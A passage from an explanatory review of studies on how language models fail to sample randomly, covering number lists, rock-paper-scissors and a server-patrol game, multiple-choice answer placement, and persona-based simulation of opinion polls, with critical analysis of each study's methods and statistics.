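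The gaps are smaller when the prompt states no probabilities, so temperature has more effect. Raising it from 1 to 2 is equivalent to taking the square root of every probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If GPT-4o's observed shares for numbers from 1 to 100 were its exact probabilities, this would cut the share of 42s from 78% to 40% or less, though 42 would still be the most common answer. These calculations also assume that one token decides the answer. When a model reasons first, temperature affects every word of the reasoning, and only an experiment can show how the answers change.

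Experiments on other models gave similar results. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) ran GPT-4o and Google's open model Gemma 3 at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.2. They asked for numbers from 15 distributions, with 1,000 separate calls for each. Only one of the 120 combinations of model, temperature and distribution passed a statistical test. When they asked GPT-4o for all 1,000 numbers in one response at a temperature of 1.2, its output for three of the distributions was garbled in five repeated attempts.

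### A thousand numbers in one response

In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues compared batches of 1,000 numbers with 1,000 separate calls for 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. They used the same kinds of test as Gu and colleagues, with a threshold of 1%, so a perfect sampler would pass about 99% of the time. They sorted the 15 distributions into three groups by complexity. The table shows the total passes across all 11 models.

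| Group of distributions | Passes in batches | Passes in separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Basic: uniform, Gaussian, a 70/30 choice | 11 of 33 | 1 of 33 |
| Intermediate: beta, binomial, Poisson, exponential | 1 of 44 | 0 of 44 |
| Complex: Cauchy, gamma and six others | 6 of 88 | 0 of 88 |
| All | 18 of 165 | 1 of 165 |

In batches, GPT-4o did best, with six passes out of 15, and three models had none. In separate calls, the only pass was by Llama 4 Scout on the 70/30 choice. Five other models had an error of 0.32 on that choice, about what a model would get by always giving the more likely answer.

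The pass rates only partly support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy falls steadily as distributions become more complex. Models did best on the basic distributions, but when drawing numbers in batches they did slightly better on the complex group than on the intermediate one. GPT-4o passed all three basic distributions, none of the four intermediate ones and three of the eight complex ones. The choice of test may contribute to the complex group's higher pass rate, because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is insensitive to errors in the rare, extreme values that make several of the complex distributions hard.

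The other evidence for a steady decline is the Wasserstein distance, which is hard to compare across distributions because it depends on the scale of the numbers. It measures how far, on average, the numbers would have to move to match the target. It averaged roughly 0.1 for basic distributions in batches and well over 1 for complex ones. A uniform distribution from 0 to 1 has a standard deviation of 0.29, while the chi-square distribution in the complex group has one of 3.2, so an error of the same relative size would look 11 times larger for the chi-square. The Cauchy distribution produces such extreme values that it has no mean, and the distance to it is infinite in theory. Its score depends heavily on which extreme values happened to be in the comparison sample.

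Zhao and colleagues varied the number of draws from 50 to 2,000 for two models and two distributions, and they report that larger samples were less accurate under both methods. This is plausible for batches, where each number depends on a growing list of earlier ones. The distance from the Gaussian target fell at first, then rose once a batch exceeded about 1,000 numbers.

The claim is hard to accept for separate calls. When a model receives one request at a time, its input does not include the total number of requests, so its distribution cannot depend on that number. Zhao and colleagues' formula implies that the error settles at a fixed level. The slight rise they measured must come from chance, a change in the service during the experiment or the way they measured it. Falling p-values are not evidence of a decline either. A coin that lands heads 52% of the time usually passes a fairness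 test after 1,000 flips and usually fails after 10,000, although its bias has not changed.

### How lists get their proportions right

Batches come closer to the target distribution than separate calls because the model can condition on what it has already written and correct the balance, as GPT-4 did in its series of coin flips. Jang and colleagues found that even short lists allow this. They asked GPT-4o for lists of different lengths and pooled 40 lists of each length. For a uniform choice from 1 to 5, the total variation distance (TV) was 0.60 for lists of one number, 0.24 for lists of two and 0.00 for lists of five, which have room for each number exactly once. For a fair coin, two flips were enough because the model could write one head and one tail.

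The result can be too accurate to be random. When GPT-4o wrote ten lists of 20 numbers from 1 to 5, each number appeared exactly 40 times in total. A perfect sampler would do this about once in 28,000 attempts. The ten lists also had the same order, so together they were no more random than one. For a target with five unequal probabilities, the model grouped equal values into long runs that matched the stated proportions. Jang and colleagues conclude that the model constructs a sequence to fit the target instead of making 20 draws.

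Gu and colleagues looked for such patterns with autocorrelation, the correlation between each number and the one a fixed number of places later. For independent draws, it is close to zero at every distance. They asked for 1,024 digits in one response, and in some batches from Gemini 2.5 Pro the digits repeated every ten places, so the first ten were enough to predict the rest. The models also often wrote the wrong number of values.

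Repeating the old draws in the prompt of each new call had a similar effect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received all its previous digits, the overall proportions were reasonably close to uniform, but the autocorrelation was negative at distances of up to about ten. Repeatedly shuffling the ten digits and dealing them all out would produce much the same pattern, with a correlation of −0.10 between neighbouring digits that shrinks to zero at a distance of ten. When the model received only its most recent digit, it tended to alternate between 7 and either 1 or 2.

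A batch may be good enough for someone who needs a data set with the right proportions and doesn't care about the order. But the first number of a batch is not a random draw. Gu and colleagues found that the first values of repeated batches did not follow the target, and Gaussian batches always began with numbers from a very small range. Batches are also less reliable for numbers that must vary together. Zhao and colleagues asked three models for pairs of Gaussian numbers with a correlation of 0.5. The second numbers passed the test for all three models when taken alone, but not when the researchers looked only at pairs whose first number was positive.

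This helps reconcile Zhao and colleagues' results with those of Renda and colleagues, who found lists worse than single draws. The earlier comparison was noisy, and the two studies tested different models. Renda and colleagues mostly tested base models, whose single draws were often less biased, and the smaller ones repeated themselves in longer lists. The 2026 models have very biased single draws but handle long lists better. Renda and colleagues had anticipated that lists might help a sufficiently powerful model whose single draws were poor.

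### Random choices inside larger tasks

People seldom ask a chatbot for just a random number, but many writing tasks involve a random choice. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write image-generator prompts describing a person in a coat. Over 1,000 separate calls, the person's gender, ethnicity, height and coat colour were supposed to follow stated distributions.

GPT-4o described men 75% of the time, against a target of 49.5%. None of its people were Hispanic, against a target of 20%, and 33.5% were Asian, against a target of 6.5%. Llama 4 Scout described women 97% of the time, and Llama 3.3 gave 96% of its people green coats, although the prompt asked for seven colours in equal shares. Every model's heights varied too little, with standard deviations between 0.9 and 5.6 cm against a target of 10 cm. Handling four attributes at once does not explain these errors, because only one of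 20 combinations of model and attribute passed when the researchers tested each attribute separately.

Models also place the correct answer unevenly when they write multiple-choice questions. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini models to write questions and found that the correct answer was usually C. Their prompt did not ask for a random position, so this shows only what the models do by default. Zhao and colleagues instructed six models to spread the correct answers of medical questions evenly over A, B, C and D, and none did so. GPT-4o put 47% of the correct answers at B and 5.5% at D. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, put 55% at C, so a student could get more than half of its questions right by always choosing C.

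## Choosing unpredictably against an opponent

A biased coin flip is usually harmless, but bias is harmful when someone else gains by predicting the answer. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses rock half the time tends to lose to anyone who notices and plays paper.

Let r, p and s be the probabilities that a player chooses rock, paper and scissors, and count a win as 1 point, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. An opponent who knows these probabilities earns an average of

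- r − s by playing paper,
- p − r by playing scissors,
- s − p by playing rock.

The three amounts add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all are zero, which requires r = p = s = 1/3. Any other proportions give the opponent a move that gains points on average. For example, against 50% rock and 25% each of paper and scissors, paper gains 0.25 points per round.

A mixed strategy is a plan to choose at random in fixed proportions. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time at the Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Other games require unequal proportions. If a win with rock counted double, the equilibrium would be 1/4 rock, 1/2 paper and 1/4 scissors. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) tests language models on a version of the game with these same proportions. The order of moves must also be unpredictable. A player who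 cycles through rock, paper and scissors loses every round once an opponent spots the cycle.

### An attacker who watches the guard

Gu and colleagues turned this problem into a security task. A model guards four servers and inspects one per call. An attacker who has learned how often the model inspects each server then attacks one, and the attack succeeds unless the model inspects that server. The best target is the server with the lowest inspection probability, so the attacker's success rate is

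1 − min(p_A, p_B, p_C, p_D).

The smallest of four probabilities that add up to 1 is at most 1/4, so no patrol can hold the attacker's chance of success below 75%. Only a uniform patrol holds it to 75%.

Gu and colleagues made 1,024 separate calls to each of three Gemini models. They mentioned the attacker in the prompt and stated that each server should be equally likely to be selected.

| Patrol | Share of inspections at the least-inspected server | Attacker's success rate |
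|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.4% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Chance explains almost none of the gap. In 1,024 draws from a perfect sampler, the least-inspected server would get slightly less than a quarter of the inspections, so the attacker's measured success rate would be about 77%.

An attacker who targets the least-inspected server would succeed 75% of the time against a uniform patrol and 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model inspected server C in 70.0% of calls and B in 29.7%, which left about three inspections for A and D together. An attacker could find this gap quickly, because a sample of 20 inspections would include neither A nor D 94% of the time. A uniform patrol would miss at least one server in only about 1% of such samples. The bias makes no difference against an attacker who picks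 a server at random, since either patrol stops a quarter of those attacks.

### Not knowing the proportions, or not producing them

A model can play badly because it does not know the right proportions, or because it knows them but cannot produce them. The patrol task is evidence of the second problem, because the prompt supplied the proportions. Other game experiments are harder to interpret.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the base Llama 3.1 model, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters, with Meta's post-trained version and three versions from Tulu 3, an openly published post-training recipe. The first Tulu version had only supervised fine-tuning on example responses, the second added preference tuning by a method called DPO, and the full version then added reinforcement learning.

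Each model played 500 games of rock-paper-scissors, with ten rounds per game, against a program that could read its token probabilities. Before each round, the program found the model's most likely move and played the move that beats it. In a second game, the model chose a hiding place and the program searched the most likely one. A player who picks uniformly at random among seven hiding places wins six rounds in seven on average. The table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points.

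| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Meta's post-trained version | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |
| Tulu, fine-tuning only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, with DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |

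The base model did best in every column but was still far from uniform. In hide-and-seek, the program wins exactly when the model hides in the place it is most likely to choose, so the loss rate shows how concentrated the model's choices were. A uniform hider would lose 14.3% of rounds. The larger base model lost 24.5%, and Meta's post-trained version of the same size lost 69%.

The rock-paper-scissors scores may understate how exploitable the models are, because the program always countered the model's most likely move. If a model played rock 42% of the time, scissors 38% and paper 20%, the program would play paper and earn 0.04 points per round, although rock would earn 0.18. The post-trained models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, but the base models did not show this pattern consistently.

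These results do not show why the models played badly. The prompts named the game, listed any earlier rounds and asked for a move, so a model might have failed because it never considered how often to play each move. The base model's better score is not evidence of better strategy. A base model that is unsure which move a player would write next spreads its probability over several moves, which makes it harder to exploit whether or not it understands the game.

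West and Potts suggest that the loss of unpredictability may even be good for safety, because agents use mixed strategies mainly in competitive and possibly deceptive settings. But defenders need mixed strategies too, as the patrol task shows.

### Models that state the equilibrium and miss it

In *The Illusion of Randomness*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to reason about the Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors and then choose a move. Each model played 100 separate games at a temperature of 1. Every model correctly stated that each move should have a probability of 1/3, but the total variation distance of their choices from uniform ranged from 0.107 to 0.667.

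A perfect sampler would average about 0.06 in 100 games and reach 0.107 roughly 7% of the time. The best result, from GPT-4 Turbo, is therefore consistent with perfect sampling, but the others are not. Seven models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, chose the same move in at least 84% of games, and Qwen 2.5 Max did so in every game. These models date from early 2025 or before, but the newer Gemini models had the same problem in the patrol task.

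Guo and colleagues call this a gap between cognition and behaviour. But a model may understand the equilibrium and still have no reason to randomise in a single game. If the opponent plays each move a third of the time, rock, paper and scissors all score zero on average, so always choosing rock does no worse than randomising. The prompt also asked for a move "based on your reasoning" and did not explicitly require a random one.

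Another experiment by Guo and colleagues largely answers this objection. They gave models six meaningless strings of letters, told them that each had a probability of 1/6, and asked for one outcome that followed this distribution. The models had the proportions, as in the patrol task, but still strongly favoured the strings in the middle of the list.

Vidler and Walsh (2025), in *Playing games with Large language models*, tested whether telling a model to randomise makes its choices less predictable. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, play 100 single rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a copy of itself, answering with one letter. It chose rock 75% of the time. The share rose to 90% when they added the word "randomly" to the instructions, and was 87% when they also stated that the optimal strategy was to randomise.

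This looks like another failure to carry out a known strategy, but the evidence is weaker because the model may have ignored the advice. Vidler and Walsh also tested the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The equilibrium here is a fixed move. In single rounds, telling the model that the equilibrium was mutual defection raised its defection rate only from about 4% to 13%. The model may have had reasons to cooperate anyway, but it did not reliably act on a stated equilibrium even when doing so required no randomness.

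The use of a copy as the opponent also hides the cost of predictable play. In a series of 1,000 rounds with the full history in the prompt, the two copies chose rock 87% of the time, paper 12% and scissors 1%, and they tied in 80% of rounds. Vidler and Walsh suggest that the models had learned to avoid losses by settling for ties. A shared habit is a simpler explanation. Two players who independently follow those proportions would tie in

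0.87² + 0.12² + 0.01² = 0.77,

or 77% of rounds. Playing rock so often is also a poor way to avoid losses, since an opponent who always played paper would win 87% of rounds and lose 1%.

### What tips the choice

Guo and colleagues first considered whether word frequency explains which move models favour. "Paper" is more common than "rock" in all seven text collections they checked, and more than twice as common in C4, yet most models favoured rock. They conclude that word frequency alone cannot explain the bias. The test is not very informative, though, because most uses of "paper" have nothing to do with the game. They did not count how often each word appears as a player's choice, which would be more relevant.

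The choices remained far from uniform when meaningless strings replaced the three moves, so the bias does not depend entirely on what the words mean or how common they are. Position in the list also matters. With seven strings, the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose the first one 71% and 73% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3 chose the middle one 45% of the time.

Changing the order in which the prompt lists the moves can make a model much easier to exploit. In 1,000 games per order, GPT-4o chose rock 43% of the time when the prompt listed rock, paper, scissors, and 92% when it listed scissors, rock, paper. An opponent who always played paper would earn 0.26 points per round in the first case and 0.91 in the second.

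GPT-4.5 usually chose the move that beats the first one listed. When rock came first, it picked paper in about 70% of games. Its responses suggest that it treated the first move listed as the opponent's likely choice and tried to counter it. The model had just described the equilibrium strategy, but abandoned it to try to outguess an opponent it knew nothing about, which is a different fault from trying to choose at random and failing.

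Irrelevant text can also shift the choice. When Guo and colleagues inserted a sentence about a man skipping rocks across a lake, the models became more likely to play rock. Similar sentences made paper and scissors more likely. An opponent who can add text to the prompt may therefore be able to influence the next move as well as predict it.

### Leaving the draw to a tool

One remedy is to let the agent call a random-number tool. A single line of code can pick one of four servers with equal probability, and this works if the generator starts from a fresh seed, or starting value, each time. It would hold the attacker in the patrol task to 75%. If the developer knows in advance that a choice must be random, ordinary software can make it without the model.

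The tool makes the random draw, but someone must still choose the probabilities. Suppose an agent guards two servers, one worth 3 to an attacker and the other worth 1, and can inspect only one at a time. If it inspects the valuable server with probability p, the attacker expects to gain 3(1 − p) from attacking that server and p from attacking the other. The agent minimizes the attacker's best expected gain by making these equal, which gives p = 3/4 and a gain of 0.75. If the agent called the tool with equal probabilities, the draw would still be random, but the attacker could expect to gain 1.5 by attacking the valuable server.

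An agent must also recognise that it needs to randomise. The patrol prompt included an attacker, and rock-paper-scissors is a textbook example of a mixed strategy, so stating these equilibria correctly is weak evidence that a model would recognise the need in less familiar situations. The multiple-choice test by Gu and colleagues, in which the correct answer was usually C, is closer to ordinary use because the prompt contained no reference to guessing students or randomness.

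That test therefore cannot show whether the models recognized that the position should vary or whether they could have varied it if asked. A random-number tool would make no difference unless the model used it without being told to. An agent that chooses which expense claims to audit could have the same problem if its instructions are only to pick a few each week. Employees who learned which kinds of claims it tends to skip could then submit false claims of those kinds.

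## Simulating survey respondents

Simulating an opinion poll requires information about people, because the right proportions are the shares of a group that chose each option, rather than something set by rules as in a coin flip or a game of rock-paper-scissors. A model needs accurate information about those shares and must also reproduce them in its answers.

Researchers use simulated respondents to try out questionnaires before a real survey and to populate simulations of social behaviour. In the usual method, called silicon sampling, they give the model a short description of a person (a persona), ask how that person would answer, and pool the answers from many personas. This works only if the proportions of the pooled answers roughly match those in a real survey.

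### Polls as a test

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) turned American opinion polls into a test called OpinionQA. The questions come from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. The target distribution is the share of respondents who chose each option, weighted to represent the population. The model's distribution is taken from the token probabilities of the options. One OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, typically gave more than 99% of the probability to a single option, a level of agreement that is rare in opinion polls.

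Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the approach to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA. It has 2,556 questions, of which 2,203 come from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their beliefs. They compared the token probabilities of an Anthropic model with each country's answers, using the Jensen–Shannon distance as the measure of error. If m = (p + q)/2 is the average of the two distributions, this distance is

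√[½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Comparing each distribution with the average keeps the result finite even when one of them gives an option zero probability.

The model's answers were closest to those of the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but on some questions they were far more concentrated than any country's. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave the economy 1.35%, compared with 41% in the United States, 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia.

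That prompt named no population, so the 1.35% may simply reflect the assistant's own answer. Asking how someone from Russia would answer tests simulation more fairly. On sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" 0.8% by default and 73.9% when it answered as someone from Russia. The real Russian share was about 31%. Another 42% of Russians chose "morally acceptable", to which the model gave 0.5%. Naming the country replaced one concentrated distribution with another, and the TV from the real answers was still at least 0.43.

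### Describing a group and answering for it

Token probabilities may be a poor guide to what a model has learned about a group. Meister and colleagues compared them with two alternatives: having the model give a sequence of 30 answers in one response, and having it state the distribution. They first tested a weighted coin, with the probability of heads given in the prompt. The token probabilities for H and T did not match the given probability, while the sequences and stated distributions were much closer.

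They then tested five models on 100 contentious OpinionQA questions, 100 GlobalOpinionQA questions, and a new set that asked people how likely they were to read each of 235 books. The prompts named a group, such as Democrats or women, and in a second condition also included the group's real answers to five similar questions. The table gives the TV from the group's real answers, averaged over both conditions. A dash means no reported value.

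| Model | Stated distribution | Sequence of 30 answers | Token probabilities | Token probabilities with adjusted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

A guess that gives every option an equal share has a TV of 0.363 on these questions. The unadjusted token probabilities of all three models did worse, even though equal shares contain no information about anyone's opinions. GPT-4 had the largest error by token probabilities and nearly the smallest by stated distribution, so the ranking of models depends heavily on how error is measured. Adjusting the temperature halved GPT-4's error but barely helped Llama 3, possibly because no temperature can correct a wrong ranking of the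 options.

Meister and colleagues call the extra error when a model generates a sequence of answers, rather than stating their distribution, the knowledge-to-simulation gap. The gap ranges from 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 44% for Claude Opus. Some of it may come from sampling error, which is 0.115 for 30 draws and does not affect stated distributions. Independent errors combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares, so 30 perfect draws from GPT-3.5 Turbo's stated distributions would have an error of about 0.31, almost the same as the 0.318 of its sequences. For Claude Opus, the same calculation gives 0.25, well below the 0.325 of its sequences, so sampling error alone cannot account for its gap.

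Crowd workers also estimated the percentages for the American questions and the books. Their average TV was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated distributions and 0.237 for its sequences. Four of the five models beat the crowd workers when stating a distribution. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 0.259. Meister and colleagues stress that this is a low bar. People are known to be poor at predicting the opposing party's opinions, and nobody would replace a survey with participants' guesses about what others think.

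The measured shares for the book questions are also noisy. If 346 people rated 26 books each, every book received about 38 ratings, or 19 per party if the parties were equally represented. With so few ratings, the measured shares would differ from a party's true shares by a TV of about 0.15, so even a perfect forecast would appear to have that much error. This may help explain why naming the group improved the answers less for books than for political questions.

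Some errors are plainly stereotypes. When the prompt named Democrats, the models described 25% of them as "very likely" to read a given book, compared with 12% of the real Democrats in the sample, and 13% as "very unlikely" to read it, compared with 33%. Supplying the group's real answers to similar questions reduced this error considerably.

### A hundred personas or one question

Jang and colleagues tested silicon sampling with GPT-4o at a temperature of 1. They chose 100 OpinionQA questions with five ordered options and wrote 100 personas from combinations of race, sex, age, education, income and party in Pew's data. Each persona answered each question once. For comparison, they also asked the model once per question, without a persona, to give the percentage of the population choosing each option.

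The pooled persona answers had an average total variation distance (TV) of 0.46 from the Pew results, compared with 0.22 for the stated distributions. Sampling noise explains little of the 0.46, since 100 perfect draws from five equally likely options would have an average TV of about 0.08. Stated distributions were also more accurate on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with TVs of 0.24 to 0.29, compared with 0.44 to 0.53 for personas. Their advantage was smaller on 24 questions with two to four options.

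Jang and colleagues also tested whether the model failed because the personas did not resemble the people who had answered each question. They used the survey weights to draw 100 actual respondents per question and gave the model those respondents' six attributes. The error was 0.48, not significantly different from the earlier 0.46, so a mismatch in those attributes does not explain the failure. Attributes missing from the descriptions could still matter.

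Across all 100 questions, the error in the persona answers was practically uncorrelated with the error in the model's stated distributions, which suggests that personas don't fail only where the model knows little about public opinion. On the 25 questions with the worst stated distributions, the persona answers had an even larger error, 0.49 against 0.34.

Jang and colleagues tested how much a single persona's answers vary by pairing 20 questions with five personas and repeating the same call 50 times for each of the 100 pairs. The model gave the same answer every time in 57 pairs, and gave one answer in more than 90% of calls in 80 pairs. The average entropy was 9% of the maximum for five options. Fifty identical answers rule out an evenly divided choice, but they do not prove certainty, because an answer with a probability of 99% would produce them 61% of the time.

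Some applications need individual answers, for example when a simulated person's later behaviour depends on an earlier reply. For these, Jang and colleagues vary the prompt by choosing at random, for each call, from 36 combinations of four option orders, three question wordings and three persona placements. They call the method Prompt-Perturbed Argyle, after Lisa Argyle, the lead author of the original persona method. It cut the error by 21%, from 0.46 to 0.36, without any extra calls. In a test on 13 questions, changing only the option order achieved 60% of the gain, changing only the wording achieved 56%, and changing both achieved nearly all of it. Random changes to spaces, punctuation and the opening of the prompt achieved only 13% of the gain.

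The gain could come merely from flatter answers. If a model always chose the first option on the list, shuffling the options would produce equal shares without any knowledge of public opinion. Equal shares had an error of 0.363 on Meister and colleagues' questions, so an error of 0.36 is not impressive by itself, though the two sets of questions differ.

Jang and colleagues have some evidence that the added variation does more than even out the answers. On two open models, the varied prompts brought the pooled answers closer to the model's own stated distribution than to equal shares. Democratic and Republican personas also differed in the same direction as real Democrats and Republicans on 76% of questions, up from 64%, but there were only 25 questions, so this is an improvement of three.

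### How a flat guess can score well

Stated distributions tend to be too flat, which is the opposite fault from token probabilities. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) measured the entropy of both on the World Values Survey as a fraction of its maximum, where 0 means one answer is certain and 1 means all options have equal shares.

| Source of the answers | Stated distribution | Token probabilities |
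|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.87 | 0.42 |

Human answers averaged 0.77 across 66 countries and regions, so the stated distributions were somewhat flatter than these answers, and the token probabilities were much more concentrated.

Flatness can earn a good score. Liu and colleagues use an alignment score that Santurkar and colleagues introduced,

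1 − W/(n − 1),

where n is the number of ordered options and W is the Wasserstein distance, counted in steps along the scale. Suppose that real answers on a four-option scale are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Equal shares would have to move half a step on average, which gives a score of 0.83. A guess of 100% for the first option would have to move a full step, which gives 0.67, although it correctly identifies the most common answer. TV ranks the two guesses in the same order, with errors of 0.20 and 0.60. Equal shares can never have an alignment score below 0.5, because even if everyone chose the option at one end, the answers would have to move only half the length of the scale on average.

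Liu and colleagues asked OLMo 3.1, an open model, for distributions of survey answers without naming a country. Among the 66 countries and regions, its answers matched the United States best, with a score of 0.892, and Mongolia second best, with 0.888, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Opinion in Mongolia is unusually evenly spread, which helps explain the high score. Giving every answer an equal share would have scored 0.863 for Mongolia, compared with 0.800 for the United States. The model improved on equal shares by only 0.025 for Mongolia, compared with 0.092 for the United States.

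Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, had earlier found a surprisingly high score for Mongolia with another model, DeepSeek-R1. They suggested the model might have learned about the country indirectly, from regional media or text in other languages. A flat distribution is a simpler explanation. Their results already gave reason to doubt that the model had learned about Mongolia, because the worldwide average of human answers matched Mongolia's answers better than DeepSeek-R1 did.

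The top option in a model's stated distribution can also differ from the option with the highest token probability, which is the answer the model is most likely to give. When the 2026 prompts named a country, the two differed on 37% of World Values Survey questions, averaged over the three models. A developer who looked only at the stated percentages would often be wrong about how the model answers as a respondent. Neither method was clearly better at finding the answer that real respondents chose most often. On a scale where 1 is an exact match and near misses earn partial credit, stated distributions scored 0.77 to 0.81 and token probabilities 0.75 to 0.81.

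Some of these disagreements are probably trivial. If a model states 31% for one option and 30% for another, its top answer depends on a single percentage point, but a mismatch there adds as much to the 37% figure as a complete reversal would. Such near ties are likely when the stated distributions are so flat.

Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two distributions, with the weight chosen so that its top answer usually agrees with the token probabilities. Across six models and three sets of questions, agreement rose from 72% to 96%, while the total variation distance from real answers rose from 0.29 to 0.34. The average may describe the model's behaviour more faithfully, but a pollster has no reason to prefer it, because it matches real answers less closely.

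### Disagreement between people and randomness within one person

Researchers who use silicon sampling treat each persona call as a random draw, and Jang and colleagues take identical answers as a sign that no such draw occurs. But a poll in which 60% agree does not show that any individual answers at random. If each person is asked once, the result could be the same whether 60% of people always agree and 40% never do, or everyone has a 60% chance of agreeing each time.

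For a yes-or-no question, let p be one person's probability of answering yes, and let P be the average of p over the population. Then

P(1 − P) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

The left side is the variance of the answers in the poll. The first term on the right is the randomness within individuals, and the second is the disagreement between them. With P = 0.6, the total is 0.24. If everyone has a fixed view, all the variance comes from disagreement, and a perfect simulation of any one person would give the same answer every time.

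The 57 pairs with identical answers are therefore not by themselves evidence of a fault. Real people may change some of their answers if interviewed again, but one-time polls do not measure how often.

The personas were far from complete, however. People can share the same race, sex, age, education, income and party and still disagree. The prompt does not identify which of them is answering, so each call should sample from the distribution of answers among everyone who fits the description. Suppose that a policy is supported by 70% of one group and 55% of another group of equal size. True support is 62.5%, but a model that always gives each group's majority answer would put it at 100%. Such a model can still look accurate overall when its errors happen to cancel. If support in the second group were 40%, the model would put overall support at 50%, close to the true 55%.

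The error in the pooled answers is a failure even if every real person has a fixed view. In the matched test, the descriptions came from people who had answered the question, so their own answers would have reproduced the poll apart from sampling noise. The model's answers missed it by 0.48. The model may have given majority answers or matched opinions to the wrong people, and the experiment does not separate these causes. But on 6 of 50 questions, all the personas gave the same answer regardless of party, which would almost never happen in a real survey of 100 people on an opinion question with five options.

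Varying the prompts gave evidence that the simulated people do not hold settled opinions. When the order and wording changed between calls, the average entropy of a single persona's answers rose from 9% of the maximum to 35%. A person with a firm view would choose the same answer wherever it appeared in the list. Real respondents are also somewhat sensitive to order and wording, so part of this effect may be realistic. Even so, much of the apparent consistency came from repeating an identical prompt rather than from the persona.

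The argument about fixed views does not apply to errors on prompts that name a whole group. Meister and colleagues, for example, asked for an answer from a group of Democrats without describing any individual, so the target included disagreement among Democrats. GPT-4's token probabilities missed their targets by 0.55 on average.

Liu and colleagues' country prompts are more ambiguous, because they asked for an answer from "a typical respondent". Always giving the most common answer is a reasonable response, so concentrated token probabilities are not clearly wrong there. The 37% mismatch is harder to excuse, since a country's most common answer should not depend on how the model expresses it. A partial defence is that "typical" could also mean in the middle of the scale. If five ordered options have shares of 30%, 25%, 10%, 20% and 15%, the first is the most common answer, but the middle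 respondent chooses the second.

People's fixed views also limit how far stated distributions can replace personas. For a single question, ordinary software can draw answers from the stated percentages, as Meister and colleagues suggest. But if a simulated person must answer several questions, separate draws lose the connections between answers. Suppose half the public supports both of two policies and the other half supports neither. Independent draws would get both percentages right, but half of the simulated people would support exactly one policy, which no real person does. A distribution over combinations of answers would preserve the connection, but 20 questions with five options each have about 95 trillion combinations.

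## The same models before and after post-training

Most of the models that sample badly are assistants, so post-training is a plausible cause. Some developers publish both an assistant and the base model it came from, which lets researchers give both the same task. Any difference must then come from post-training or from the prompt. The prompt matters because a base model only continues text and may not answer a bare instruction.

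### Single numbers and lists of ten

West and Potts also asked the Llama 3.1 base models and the four post-trained versions used in their games for a random integer from 0 to 10, collecting 1,500 valid answers from each model. The base models' answers were clearly not uniform, but the post-trained versions' answers were much further from uniform, with chi-square statistics roughly ten or more times larger. Meta's version was the furthest from uniform and answered 7 most of the time, while the Tulu version with only supervised fine-tuning came closest to the base. The base models also gave 7 more often than any other number, so post-training seems to have strengthened an existing preference. Every 70B version, including the base, was further from uniform than its 8B counterpart.

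A base model's token probabilities are generally more spread out, which could explain why it does better on a task where answers should be evenly distributed. West and Potts tested this by raising the temperature of the 8B post-trained models, up to 3, until their next-token entropy at least matched the base model's. The post-trained models were still further from uniform than the base model, and much of the added randomness went to tokens that were not valid answers.

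The results changed when the models wrote ten numbers in one response. The table gives the chi-square statistic for how often each number appeared. This statistic would average 10 for independent draws from a perfect sampler.

| Model | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 13.9 | 29.2 |
| Meta's post-trained version | 115.1 | 43.6 |
| Tulu, fine-tuning only | 52.3 | 21.8 |
| Tulu, with DPO | 100.8 | 22.9 |
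| Tulu, full recipe | 129.1 | 18.3 |

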